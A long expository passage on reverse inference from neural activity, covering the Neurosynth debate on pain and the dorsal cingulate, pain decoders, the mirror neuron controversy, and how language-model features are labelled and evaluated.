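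The words rank differently when sorted by even-prior probability. At the point (0, 22, 26), measured in millimetres from a standard origin, Yarkoni found "experiencing" at 86%, "pain" at 82% and "empathic" at 81%. At another point in the region, the top words were "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned". Lieberman and Eisenberger had avoided these probabilities because small samples can inflate them, which may well be why "experiencing" came first. But using z-scores doesn't make up for a lack of data, and Yarkoni advised withholding judgement on words with too few studies.

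The main comparison also tested pain against only three of the more than 3,000 terms in Neurosynth. It left out fear, reward and the control of bodily functions such as heart rate, all of which other researchers had linked to the dorsal cingulate and which showed up there in Neurosynth's reverse maps. Yarkoni compared pain directly with several other topics, using only studies that mentioned one topic but not the other. Pain activated the region more often than emotion or touch did, but there was no clear difference between pain and salience, fear or bodily control. Such comparisons use only a few hundred studies, so they could easily miss a real difference. The results therefore don't show that pain and fear activate the region equally often, but they also don't support the claim that it responds selectively to pain.

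Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had meant selectivity in a weak sense, which requires pain to be a more reliable source of activity in the region than "the other terms of interest", but not the only source. Yarkoni (2015) answered in *Still not selective* that this definition would also allow a paper called "The dACC is selective for fear" if pain were left out of the comparison. Yarkoni proposed that a selective region should have a robust association with one function and a negligible one with every other readily available candidate. Lieberman and Eisenberger said that they had left out fear and bodily responses because these belong to the same family of distress-related processes as pain, but if that is true, the region is selective for the whole family rather than for pain in particular.

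Even a perfect comparison of words would have a bias that is hard to remove. Experimenters can easily hurt someone in a scanner, and the effect is large, whereas most emotion experiments use pictures that hardly upset anyone. A region that played the same part in pain and fear would therefore be active more often in the pain studies. Any reverse inference from a database has this problem, because its counts depend on how strongly experimenters produced each state as well as on what the region does.

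### How the prior produces 82% or 12%

*Pain in the ACC?*, a 2016 letter by Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, examined one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had called pain-selective, at (0, 10, 34). Neurosynth listed 647 studies with activity within 8 mm of it. Members of Wager's laboratory used titles and abstracts to classify the first 240 by topic. Only 12% were about pain, while half were about some form of cognition.

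How can pain have a probability of 82% in one analysis and 12% in another? The figures concern different points in the cingulate, and one comes from counting words and the other from human readers. But the prior alone could account for the gap. A posterior of 82% from an even prior implies a Bayes factor of 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. The same Bayes factor gives these results:

| Prior probability of pain | Posterior probability of pain |
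|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 3% | 12% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 98% |

The 3% is only an illustration, but according to Yarkoni, "pain" does occur in about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth. With that prior, the probability of pain is at most about 20% anywhere in the brain, and it is highest in the rear of the insula. In most of the dorsal cingulate it is 10% or less. "Motor", which occurs in about 18% of studies, is a better guess throughout the region, even where its z-score is much lower than that of "pain".

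Nobody knows the right prior for a person in a scanner. The share of pain studies in a database reflects what scientists choose to study, and pain might be much more common in ordinary life. Yarkoni concluded that activity in the dorsal cingulate in a single study gives almost no information about whether pain is present.

Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Wager et al*, argued that the letter's method underestimated the region's contribution to pain, and called for "hit rate-adjusted effects" and "fair priors". A hit rate is the share of all pain studies that activate the region. The letter's method instead used the share of activations that came from pain studies, which will be low for any topic that few people study. With fair priors, pain again ranked ahead of executive, conflict and salience processes.

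They were right about the 12%. If about 3.5% of all studies concern pain, a posterior of 12% means that observing the activity raises the odds of pain nearly fourfold, which is moderate evidence. Wager and colleagues had also said that the figure for pain was on a par with those for language, emotion, attention and memory. But "memory" occurs in about 16% of the studies in Neurosynth, so a posterior of 12% for memory would make activity at this point slight evidence against memory. These calculations are rough, because classifying studies by word counts can give different results from having a reader judge what they concern.

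None of this justifies the original paper's title. The reply compared pain with the same three alternatives as before, and a fair prior strengthens the case for fear and reward as much as the case for pain. Torre and colleagues also cited half a century of lesion and single-cell studies as evidence that the region is central to pain. But it can also be central to several other things, and Wager and colleagues noted that only a small minority of its neurons respond to pain. The evidence supports a more modest claim, which Yarkoni had accepted from the start, that parts of the dorsal cingulate, especially towards the rear, are active more often in studies of pain than in most other studies.

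### Reading whole patterns

A pattern of activity across the whole brain may be stronger evidence than activity in a single region. A decoder is a classifier that takes the activity of many voxels and returns a category. Yarkoni and colleagues built one from Neurosynth's tables and tested it on 281 maps from individual volunteers who had done a memory task, looked at unpleasant pictures or felt painful heat. Random guessing among these three categories would have been right a third of the time.

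| True state | Share of its maps that the decoder recognised (sensitivity) | Share of other maps that it correctly ruled out (specificity) | Bayes factor of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 94% | 80% | 4.7 |
| Emotion | 70% | 86% | 5 |
| Pain | 65% | 98% | about 32 |

The Bayes factor is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (one minus the specificity). The decoder missed a third of the pain maps, but "pain" was by far the most reliable of its three classifications. Its Bayes factor was much higher than the 2.3 for Broca's area, although the only alternatives to pain were a memory task and unpleasant pictures.

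The 28 maps the decoder missed had little activity in the rear of the insula. Yarkoni and colleagues suggested that these volunteers may have felt a different kind of discomfort, caused more by emotion than by the heat. That explanation is also a reverse inference, and a simpler explanation is that the decoder was wrong.

With a longer list of 25 terms, the decoder chose correctly between two terms 72% of the time on average. It could not distinguish "executive" from "working memory" at all, presumably because papers use the terms almost interchangeably. Neurosynth has since grown to 14,371 studies, and researchers can upload a brain map to find the terms associated with it, as *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics* describes. The results are useful for generating hypotheses, but researchers can easily mistake a list of similar maps for a list of probable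 mental states. *Neurosynth Compose*, which introduces a newer platform for custom analyses, reports that the literature contains over 60,000 studies. Adding more studies will help only to a limited extent, because papers on "executive" function use the word loosely.

### A signature of pain

Most decoders learn directly from labelled scans, much as a probe learns from a model's activations, and researchers then test them on scans that they kept out of the training. A common type computes a weighted sum of the signals,

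$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the signal in voxel $j$, $w_j$ is the weight that training gives it and $b$ is a constant. The classifier returns one category if $s$ is positive and the other if it is negative. Weiskopf describes a well-known experiment by Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong, who trained a classifier to tell whether people were looking at stripes tilted one way or the other. They then superimposed the two sets of stripes and asked people to attend to one of them. The classifier could usually tell which, although the image on the screen was the same.

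The best-known decoder for a feeling is the neurologic pain signature, which Tor Wager's group introduced in 2013. The group applied heat to volunteers' arms and trained a set of weights to predict how much pain they reported. In new volunteers, the signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity, a Bayes factor of about 13. In a harder test, people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up looked at photographs of their former partners. The signature separated physical pain from this social pain with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity, and the Bayes factor fell to about 3. When the task was only to pick which of two scans of the same person involved more physical pain, the signature was right 95% of the time. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what alternative the decoder was tested against.

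Later tests made it clearer what the signature tracks. *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based Neurologic Pain Signature* pooled eight studies with 295 participants. Within one person, the signature tracked changes in reported pain from trial to trial very well, with an effect size of 1.45, where 0.8 counts as large. It was much worse at tracking differences between people, where its correlation with reported pain was only 0.20, so it accounted for about 4% of those differences. Yet its scores were highly repeatable within a day, with a reliability of 0.84. The signature evidently picks up some stable difference between people, most of which is not a difference in reported pain.

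In healthy adults, a placebo reduces the pain that people report but barely changes the signature. The signature seems to follow mainly signals from the body and the pain that results directly from them. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a patient isn't suffering, and greater accuracy at detecting pain from heat on the arm wouldn't change that.

### What a decoder leaves open

A decoder can only output the categories it was given. Lieberman and Eisenberger rightly made this criticism of the pain signature's method. A classifier trained on painful and painless trials will probably give the cingulate a large weight, but we can't tell from this whether the cingulate responds to pain or to anything that grabs attention. Adding memory trials would rule out memory but no other explanation. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones in a language model has the same limitation,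 and will return "true" or "false" even for a recipe, which is neither.

A decoder's weights may not show where in the brain a process happens. Weiskopf argues that decoding does not by itself solve the problem of reverse inference, partly because its results are unstable and partly because they do not identify causes. If one region carries out a process and also excites a second region, activity in the second may predict the process just as well.

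Weights can mislead even more directly. Suppose voxel 1 carries a signal plus some noise from the person's breathing, and voxel 2 carries only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best decoder computes $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers the signal exactly. Voxel 2 contains no information about the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as voxel 1's. If two voxels carry identical information, a decoder can put all the weight on either one and do equally well, so a small weight doesn't show that a voxel is uninformative.

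The deepest problem with decoders, which probes share, is that a classifier may extract information that the rest of the brain or network does not use or cannot extract. For this reason, Klein, J. Brendan Ritchie and David Kaplan reject what they call the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if we can decode information from a pattern of activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Some probes succeed even on artificial networks with random weights.

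Checking the decoder against behaviour is a partial remedy. Tijl Grootswagers, Radoslaw Cichy and Thomas Carlson did this in 2018 for the categories of seen objects. A classifier draws a boundary between two categories, and some images produce activity farther from that boundary than others. If the brain uses the same information to categorise the images, those far from the boundary should be easy, so people should sort them quickly. Distance from the boundary predicted people's responses in only some of the places where the group could decode the category, most strongly towards the front of the lower temporal lobe.

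The match with behaviour is still a correlation. A clear photograph of a typical dog might both produce a distinctive pattern in one brain region and prompt a fast answer that depends on a different region. Researchers would have to disrupt the first region to find out whether people need it to recognise the dog.

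## Mirror neurons: shared activation read as shared function

Mirror neurons are cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches somebody else perform a similar one. Many researchers concluded that these cells are how the monkey understands what it sees, and some went on to explain human language, empathy and autism in the same way. This is the most famous inference from shared activity to shared function, and it began with recordings from single cells, not with blurred scans or coarse databases. The cells are real, but researchers have found it much harder to establish what they do.

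### The recordings in Parma

In the summer of 1991, Vittorio Gallese and Giacomo Rizzolatti at the University of Parma were recording from area F5 of the macaque premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. Cells in F5 tend to fire during particular hand actions, like grasping, holding or tearing. Some also fire when the monkey merely sees an object suited to the grip that activates them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), Gallese picked up some objects to show a monkey before the experiment started, and cells that had fired when the monkey grasped the objects fired again when he did so.

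The group's first report, *Understanding motor events* (1992), described many such cells, and its title already contained an interpretation. Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues gave a detailed account in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (1996). They recorded from 532 cells in F5 in two monkeys. An experimenter grasped pieces of food in front of the monkey, put them down, dug them out of a hole or gave them to a colleague. The experimenter also waved, made threatening gestures, mimed grasping with no object present and picked up food with pliers. Ninety-two of the cells, or 17%, fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched.

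These cells were choosy. They did not respond to food alone, to a hand alone or to mime, and they responded weakly or not at all to tools. Fifty-one of the 92 responded to the sight of only one kind of action, most often grasping. Gallese and colleagues then compared the action that set off each cell when the monkey watched with the one that set it off when the monkey acted:

| Relation between the watched and the performed action | Cells | Share |
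|---|---|---|
| Same action, done in the same way ("strictly congruent") | 29 | 31.5% |
| Related but not identical ("broadly congruent") | 56 | 60.9% |
| No clear relation | 7 | 7.6% |

The word "mirror" therefore fits fewer than a third of the cells exactly. Most of the broadly congruent cells fired when the monkey performed one particular action, but responded when it saw any of two or more actions.

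The mirror neurons might have fired because the watching monkey was moving slightly, or getting ready to. Gallese and colleagues recorded from hand and mouth muscles and saw no activity while the monkey watched. They also tested 49 cells in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly than F5 does, and none responded to the sight of an action. The mirror neurons also stopped firing while the experimenter moved the food towards the monkey, then fired again when the monkey took it. If they had been preparing the monkey's own grasp, they should have kept firing in between.

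The evidence from the primary motor cortex has not held up well. Hickok (2009) points out in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* that Tkach, Reimer and Hatsopoulos did find cells with mirror responses there in 2007. They suspected that a watching monkey covertly generates the command for the movement it sees.

Whatever their function, mirror neurons show how easily someone could misread an animal's aims from its neural activity. Suppose a cell fires in 90% of trials in which the monkey grasps a raisin and in 90% of trials in which it watches a person grasp one. The firing may be excellent evidence that somebody is grasping something, but it doesn't help distinguish the monkey grasping from the monkey watching, because the Bayes factor between the two is 1. The same problem arises with a language-model feature that is active both for the model's own situation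 and for a fictional character's.

### Cells that seem to follow goals

Three of the 92 cells fired when the monkey grasped with its hand and when it saw somebody grasp with either a hand or a mouth. Since a hand and a mouth look nothing alike, Gallese and colleagues thought these cells responded to the meaning of the action. Later experiments further supported this idea.

In 2001, Umiltà and colleagues recorded mirror neurons while a monkey watched an experimenter reach behind a screen for an object the monkey knew was there but could not see. More than half of the neurons they tested still fired. A year later, Kohler and colleagues reported that about 15% of mirror neurons respond to the sound of an action, such as cracking a peanut or ripping paper.

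In a 2008 experiment by Umiltà's group, monkeys picked up objects with two kinds of pliers. Ordinary pliers close when the hand closes, while reversed pliers close when the hand opens, so the monkeys had to make opposite movements to pick up the same object. Steinhorst and Funke (2014), in *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding*, report that activity in F5 did not differ between the two. This is good evidence that the cells respond to taking the object rather than to how the fingers move. But the monkeys were using the pliers themselves, so the result does not show what the cells contribute when a monkey watches someone else.

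Fogassi and colleagues (2005) kept the movement nearly constant and changed its purpose. They trained monkeys to grasp a piece of food and eat it, or to grasp an object and put it in a container. In some trials the container was right next to the monkey's mouth, and in some the monkey put food into it, so that neither the movement nor the object grasped was enough to identify the purpose. Some cells in the inferior parietal lobule, a region connected to F5, still fired more for one purpose than for the other. Some of these had the same preference when the monkey watched a person grasp to eat or to place. Fogassi's group concluded that the cells let the monkey predict the goal of the action it sees and so "read" the intention behind it.

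Together, the experiments with pliers and containers separate an outcome from the movements that produce it. A test of goal pursuit also requires changing how much the monkey wants the outcome, which neither experiment did.

Hickok also offers a more mundane explanation of the container experiment. A monkey about to eat opens its mouth and salivates, while one about to place an object may anticipate the feel of the container. If parietal cells receive feedback from these preparations, they will fire differently for eating and placing without representing either goal. If Fogassi's group is right, a cell tied to the goal of eating can be active in a monkey that is only watching someone else reach for food, although that monkey may well want the food too.

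### From a shared cell to an understood action

What did the Parma group mean by understanding? Gallese and colleagues defined it as the capacity to recognise that somebody is performing an action, to tell the action apart from similar ones, and to use this information to act appropriately. It did not have to involve self-consciousness. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal that grasps something can predict what will happen next, because its brain has linked the motor activity for grasping to the consequences of grasping.
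2. When it watches another animal grasp, some of the same motor activity occurs.
3. This activity has the same link to the consequences.
4. The watching animal therefore recognises what the other is doing.

The argument is attractive because it would explain how a brain gets from seeing a hand close on an apple to understanding what the hand is doing. A visual description covers only shapes and movements. The observer's own experience of grasping apples could supply the rest, and mirror neurons are in the right place to make the connection. *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996) proposed that this motor representation is "at the basis of the understanding of motor events". By 2001, Rizzolatti, Fogassi and Gallese were writing that we understand an action "because the motor representation of that action is activated in our brain".

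The recordings support only step 2. Step 3 assumes that the part of the motor activity that occurs during watching is also the part linked to the consequences. The muscles were silent, so watching a grasp doesn't reproduce everything that happens during one. For step 4, the experimenters never measured whether the monkeys recognised anything. Steinhorst and Funke object that the experiments took firing as the sign of understanding and so could not have revealed one occurring without the other.

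F5 also contains cells that fire at the sight of a graspable object, but Hickok points out that most specialists have never concluded from this that monkeys recognise objects there. The usual view is that other regions recognise the object and F5 links it to a suitable grip. F5's mirror neurons could likewise respond to the sight of an action after another region has recognised it. A good candidate for that region is the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. Its cells respond to walking, turning, reaching, tearing and many other actions, and they do not appear to fire when the monkey itself acts.

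Gallese and colleagues knew about these cells and were struck by the similarity. They considered that the superior temporal sulcus might hold the meaning of hand actions while F5 held a version for practical use. This possibility got much less attention than the idea that F5 supplies the meaning.

### How the claim spread

The same 1996 paper extended the idea to people, citing evidence that watching someone grasp makes the observer's hand muscles easier to excite and activates Broca's area, and that patients with language disorders often have trouble recognising mimed actions. Broca's area is at least partly the human counterpart of F5 and is also important for speech. Gallese and colleagues therefore suggested that similar cells might let us perceive speech by matching the sounds we hear to the movements that would produce them. Alvin Liberman had proposed a similar theory decades earlier,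 but most speech scientists had abandoned it by the 1990s.

Hickok later noted that the human evidence matched the monkey cells poorly. Monkey mirror neurons do not respond to mime, so damage to a similar human system should not have made mime hard to recognise. The scans that showed activity in Broca's area when people watched grasping had not shown overlapping activity when the same people grasped.

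Even so, the idea spread. Csibra recalls in *Mirror neurons and action observation* that admirers called the cells the most important neuroscience finding of the decade, and that theorists soon used them to explain the evolution of language, imitation and our sense of other minds. In 2005, Oberman and colleagues wrote that the cells may be critical for imitation, language, empathy and working out what others think, and noted that people with autism have difficulty with all of these. According to Quanta Magazine, more than 300 papers with "mirror neuron" in the title appeared in 2013, but by 2020 the number had fallen below 150 a year.

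Hickok objected to this reasoning because mirror neurons had been conclusively shown only in macaques, which have no language and do not imitate as adults, and not in humans, who do both. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports that researchers have since recorded mirror activity directly from neurons in surgical patients, so whether humans have these cells is no longer the weak point. But explaining empathy with them still requires assuming that their original function was understanding, and that they kept it while taking on new functions during human evolution.

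### Other explanations of the same firing

Cecilia Heyes has proposed that mirror neurons come from ordinary learning. When a monkey reaches for a raisin, it also sees its own hand reach, so cells that respond to the sight of reaching are active at the same time as cells that produce the movement. Connections between cells that are repeatedly active together grow stronger, and eventually the sight alone makes the motor cells fire. We can't see our own faces, so for facial expressions the pairing must come from mirrors or from other people, for example when a parent imitates a baby. On this account, mirror neurons did not evolve for a particular purpose, though they could still be useful.

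Another possibility is that the firing helps the observer choose a response. A goalkeeper who sees a kick needs to dive, and would be at a disadvantage if seeing the kick mainly prompted kicking. The neurons paused their firing while the food approached the monkey, which is evidence against sustained preparation of a response, but not against a brief prompt that fades.

The cells might instead predict how a movement will continue. If the motor system runs slightly ahead of what the eyes see, it can supply the next part of the movement, even when a screen hides it.

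These accounts overlap because learning explains where the responses come from, while selecting a response and predicting are functions the responses might serve. All of these accounts, like the understanding theory, lead us to expect cells that fire during both doing and watching. Discovering such cells therefore barely favors any one account over another, with a Bayes factor of roughly 1.

Other observations distinguish better between the accounts. If the cells learn when to fire, new pairings of sight and movement should change their firing. If they select the observer's response, their firing should follow the response the situation calls for, not the action being watched. Some cells show "logically related" firing, in which the watched and performed actions differ but belong together in everyday life. This fits both the learning and the response accounts. Firing for a hidden grasp fits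 the prediction account, but learning can explain it too, since a reach has so often come just before a grasp that seeing the reach may be enough to trigger the firing.

If the understanding theory is right, observers should get worse at recognising actions when researchers disturb their mirror responses. The other theories do not require this result.

### Training the mirror to reverse

*Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System* (Catmur, Walsh and Heyes, 2007) tested the learning account on people using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse through the skull excites the brain tissue below. A pulse over the motor cortex makes the hand muscles twitch. Normally, the muscle that moves the index finger sideways twitches more while a person watches an index finger move, and the little-finger muscle twitches more while they watch a little finger move.

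The experimenters measured this effect in 44 people and chose the 16 who showed it most clearly. Half then trained by making the same finger movement as a hand on a screen. The other half moved the index finger when they saw a little finger move, and the little finger when they saw an index finger move. Each person did 864 trials. Both groups saw and made the two movements equally often, so the training differed only in which movement they made in response to which.

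A day later, the effect in the second group had reversed. The sight of a little finger now produced a larger twitch in the index finger muscle, and vice versa (p = 0.001). The first group had not changed (p = 0.79), and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.016). The selection of participants is a minor concern, because people chosen for an extreme score usually score closer to the average when retested. But that would have weakened the effect in both groups, and could not have reversed it in one.

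Sixteen people is a small sample, but a later experiment with hands and feet produced a similar reversal in brain scans. Press, Catmur and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes*, also found mirror responses to shapes that people had learned to pair with hand actions. BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* quotes Heyes as saying that "it's very easy to make mirror neurons", and just as easy to stop them working as mirror neurons.

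Learning can change the responses, but this does not prove that learning produced them, because an inborn mapping might also change after 864 trials in the other direction. Oberman, Hubbard and McCleery (2014) argued that associative learning alone cannot explain how the human mirror system evolved and persists. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a continuing debate over whether genes guide the learning.

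Hickok went further, arguing from the reversal that the mirror response cannot be what allows us to recognise a movement, because people whose index finger muscles responded to the sight of a little finger "presumably" did not mistake one finger for the other. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, questioned the word "presumably". Catmur's group had not tested recognition. Hickok is surely right that participants could still tell two fingers apart, but a contribution from the motor system might appear only when the task is hard, for instance when people have to identify a movement from a brief or blurred clip. According to Press and colleagues, no study had yet examined whether this kind of training affects action understanding.

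### Patients and brain stimulation

If we understand actions using the same brain activity that produces them, people who lose the ability to perform actions should have trouble recognising them. The best evidence comes from patients with brain damage, many of whom have limb apraxia, a difficulty in carrying out skilled actions that isn't caused by muscle weakness. Hickok reviewed several studies of such patients.

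Negri and colleagues tested 37 patients who had damage on one side of the brain. Those who were worse at using objects also tended to be worse at recognising mimed actions, with a correlation of 0.58. Yet some patients were impaired only at using objects, and others only at recognising actions. Tessari and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.13) between recognising actions and using real objects in a group of 22 patients. One patient scored 20% on recognising actions and 100% on using objects, while another had no trouble with recognition and scored 57% on using objects. Pazzaglia and colleagues studied 21 patients with limb apraxia, of whom 14 had a severe deficit in recognising gestures and 7 had none.

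The 7 patients are a serious problem for the claim that we need our own motor skill to recognise what others do. But a correlation of 0.58 is large enough to need explaining. The two abilities may share a mechanism, or they may depend on neighbouring tissue that the same stroke tends to destroy. In the largest study of its kind at the time, Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) compared how well 131 stroke patients performed and recognised tool-related actions. The brain regions critical to each ability partly overlapped.

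Defenders of the theory can also reply that mirror regions exist on both sides of the brain, so a patient with damage on one side may have enough left to recognise actions. Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero gave this as one reason why a decisive lesion experiment in monkeys is not feasible. They also argued that destroying the whole system would impair the monkey so broadly that nobody could interpret the result. Hickok answers that researchers have disrupted F5 enough to spoil a monkey's grasp, and that nobody has reported a matching loss of perception. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such a loss would also go unreported if nobody had tested for it.

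For speech, the evidence against the strong theory is much clearer. Paul Broca's original patient could say little except "tan" but understood almost everything people said to him. In a modern study, nine people with the same kind of speech disorder did as well as healthy volunteers on a test of 236 spoken words. In a different, rare condition, the motor side of speech works, so patients can repeat what they hear, sometimes compulsively, but they understand very little of it.

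Some patients with damaged speech production struggle to say whether two syllables, such as "ba" and "da", are the same, and motor theorists took this as support for their theory. But Miceli and colleagues described 19 patients who did badly with syllables yet made no errors when matching spoken words to pictures, and nine others with the opposite pattern. Judging syllables therefore seems to need something, perhaps short-term memory, that understanding words does not. Using the syllable test to measure comprehension could lead to the wrong conclusion.

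Experimenters can use brain stimulation to interfere with a chosen region in healthy people. Urgesi and colleagues disrupted the ventral premotor cortex while people looked at a picture of a body and then chose which of two other pictures showed the same action. The participants answered more slowly but just as accurately. Hickok objects that people can match postures without understanding the actions.

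*Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* had a better design. Thompson, Bird and Catmur noticed that earlier experiments had mixed up identifying an action with identifying the intention behind it. You usually have to do the first before you can do the second, so someone who can't see that a person is reaching for a cup will also fail to see that the person is thirsty. The new task separated the two abilities. Disrupting the left inferior frontal gyrus, the part of the frontal lobe that includes Broca's area, affected how people identified actions but not how they identified intentions.

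### The broken mirror theory of autism

The theory that a faulty mirror system causes the social difficulties of autism came from two reverse inferences. Researchers had interpreted mirror activity as social understanding. Some then saw less of this activity in autistic people and inferred that the lower activity reduced their social understanding.

Even if the difference in activity were reliable, weak mirror activity could be a result of autism rather than a cause. Catmur and colleagues suggested that if mirror responses come from shared social experience, a child who pays less attention to other people will have fewer chances to acquire them.

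The difference has not proved reliable. Heyes and Catmur (2021) reviewed the previous decade of research in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* and concluded that researchers using both behavioural and neural measures had failed to find evidence for the theory.

### What the cells probably contribute

In the same review, Heyes and Catmur were more favourable to other proposals. They found strong evidence from patients, brain stimulation and scans that mirror regions help people copy the form of body movements. They also thought the motor system helps listeners distinguish speech sounds in noisy conditions, although it is still unclear whether mirror neurons are responsible. They concluded that mirror regions contribute to the low-level processing involved in understanding actions, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not to inferring what the person intends.

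Heyes and Catmur, quoted in *Motor Mindreading?*, interpret the scans as showing that these regions encode concrete actions, such as opening a particular bottle, and not the more abstract goal "to open". *The mirror mechanism*, a 2016 review by Rizzolatti and Corrado Sinigaglia, maintains that the cells encode "action goals rather than mere bodily movements". The two positions are closer than they look, because "goal" can refer to different levels of abstraction. Taking hold of an object is a goal compared with closing the fingers, and the pliers experiment shows that F5 cells follow goals at that level. What somebody wants the object for is a much more abstract goal.

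Hickok had raised this difficulty in 2009. Someone who tips a bottle over a glass may be filling the glass, emptying the bottle or disobeying an order not to pour, and the arm moves the same way each time. A person who wants a full glass can also turn on a tap, leave the glass out in the rain or ask someone else to fill it. If a cell is specific to a movement, we can't tell from its activity which goal is behind the movement. A cell that responded to the goal however it was achieved would hardly be a motor cell.

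Press and colleagues give the best answer to this, arguing that learned cells can still contribute to understanding without producing it alone. Their example is a person in the street who raises a hand, either to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp. The context gives each intention a prior probability. The motor system contributes knowledge of how people move when they have a given goal. The brain then compares the expected movement with the observed one and revises its estimate of the intention.

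Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxi is approaching, so hailing starts out nine times as likely as swatting. The hand then jerks in a way that is four times as likely from someone swatting a wasp. The odds are now nine to four, so there is still about a 69% chance that the person is hailing the taxi. The observer's brain is making a reverse inference, and it needs the prior as much as a scientist with a scanner does. On this view, mirror activity would supply only the factor of four. The proposal is coherent, but the stimulation results of Thompson and colleagues fit it somewhat poorly, since disrupting the source of that factor should also make intentions harder to read.

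Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia narrowed their claim in a different way. By 2010 they accepted that people can understand actions outside their own repertoire. In one imaging study, for example, frontal mirror regions responded when people watched a person speak or a monkey smack its lips, but not when they watched a dog bark, though the volunteers presumably knew what barking was. Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia called this kind of understanding "visual labelling" and linked mirror activity only to a deeper understanding "from the inside", such as a saxophonist has of another saxophonist's playing.

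Steinhorst and Funke call the revised claim circular because it defines real understanding as the kind that comes with mirror activity. Their objection is fair as the claim stands, but the claim could be repaired. Hickok accepts that a saxophonist might notice a performer holding the instrument badly when a non-player would not. If players made such judgements better than equally devoted listeners who don't play, and lost that advantage when experimenters disrupted their motor regions, then "from the inside" would refer to something measurable.

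Researchers keep finding cells with mirror properties in new places. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported neurons in mice that fire both when a mouse attacks and when it watches other mice fight. Hickok told Quanta Magazine that these are not mirror neurons by the original definition, which applies to motor cells. The name matters less than what the firing does, and the shared activation again doesn't settle that. The firing might help a mouse recognise a fight, but it might also be part of getting ready to join the fight or of being agitated by it.

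Recent work on monkeys casts doubt on the idea that individual cells mirror actions. PsyPost's *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons* describes recordings in which a single cell's firing pattern rarely matched perfectly between performing an action and watching it. Information about the type of grip was spread over many cells, with different ones active at different stages of the movement. So a cell can be active during both performing and watching while serving a different function in each.

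### Which activity explains the other

When a cell responds to both A and B, its activity gives no reason to explain B in terms of A rather than A in terms of B. The Parma group had studied F5 cells for years as cells for performing actions, so when some of them responded to the sight of a hand, the group naturally described watching as a form of inner action. A laboratory that studied vision might have found the same cells first and described grasping as a movement guided by a picture of a grasp. Something like this almost happened in 1979. Gallese and colleagues mention that another group, studying how parietal cells respond to sights and touch, reported a neuron that fired when the experimenter's hand approached a package of raisins, but did not comment on it.

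The vagueness of "understanding" then made the theory hard to refute. Catmur (2014) lists at least three things researchers have meant by it: perceiving an action, identifying its goal, and working out what the person intends in a particular context. Evidence for the simplest could be mistaken for evidence of the most impressive, and a failed test of one did not rule out the others.

Yet the 1996 definition was specific enough to test. It required a monkey to recognise an action, tell it from similar ones and act on the difference. In the experiments that made mirror neurons famous, the monkeys only had to sit and watch. An experimenter could instead have rewarded a monkey for choosing the left-hand box after seeing a precision grip and the right-hand box after seeing a whole-hand grip, then checked whether its mistakes coincided with lapses in the cells' firing and whether silencing F5 caused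 more mistakes.

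## What a labelled feature's activation shows in a language model

The Parma group described each cell by the actions that made it fire. Researchers name the features of a language model in a similar way, but a dictionary can hold millions of features, so another language model does most of the naming. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of ordinary text and collect passages in which the feature is active. For example, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, searched 2 million tokens and kept 15 short excerpts per feature, ten of them from the places where it was most active.
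2. They show such excerpts to a language model and ask what they have in common. The answer, often only a few words long, becomes the label.
3. They give the label and some new passages to a language model acting as a judge, which has to work out from the label alone where the feature is active. The better it does, the higher the label's score.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes two common versions of the third step. In "detection", the judge sorts whole passages. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. In both, the score is the chance that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper finds that scores vary mainly because of choices about how to run the procedure, so a 0.9 from one laboratory may not mean the same as a 0.9 from another.

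*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels scored better when they were based on excerpts from a feature's whole range of activity than when they were based only on excerpts from its peaks. A label based only on the peaks may not describe what the feature responds to when it is less active.

A label that is much too broad can still get a high score. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scored well. Every passage that activates this feature contains "stop" and most other passages don't, so a judge with the wrong label still gives mostly right answers. To expose the mistake, researchers would have to include plenty of passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. *FADE* (2025) warns that a single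 score is often misleading and instead rates descriptions on four measures, including responsiveness (whether the feature reacts to the concept) and purity (whether it reacts to little else).

### False alarms and misses

A feature labelled "deception" can be active when deception is absent and inactive when it is present, contrary to what someone relying on the label would expect.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) gives examples of false alarms among features whose labels sound relevant to safety. One feature, described as a "broad-spectrum safety sentinel", was only 1.09 times as active on prompts the model refused as on harmless ones. The most specialised feature was 4.04 times as active. If we treat these ratios as rough Bayes factors, activity in the first feature would raise a 50% probability of refusal to 52%, and activity in the second would raise it to 80%.

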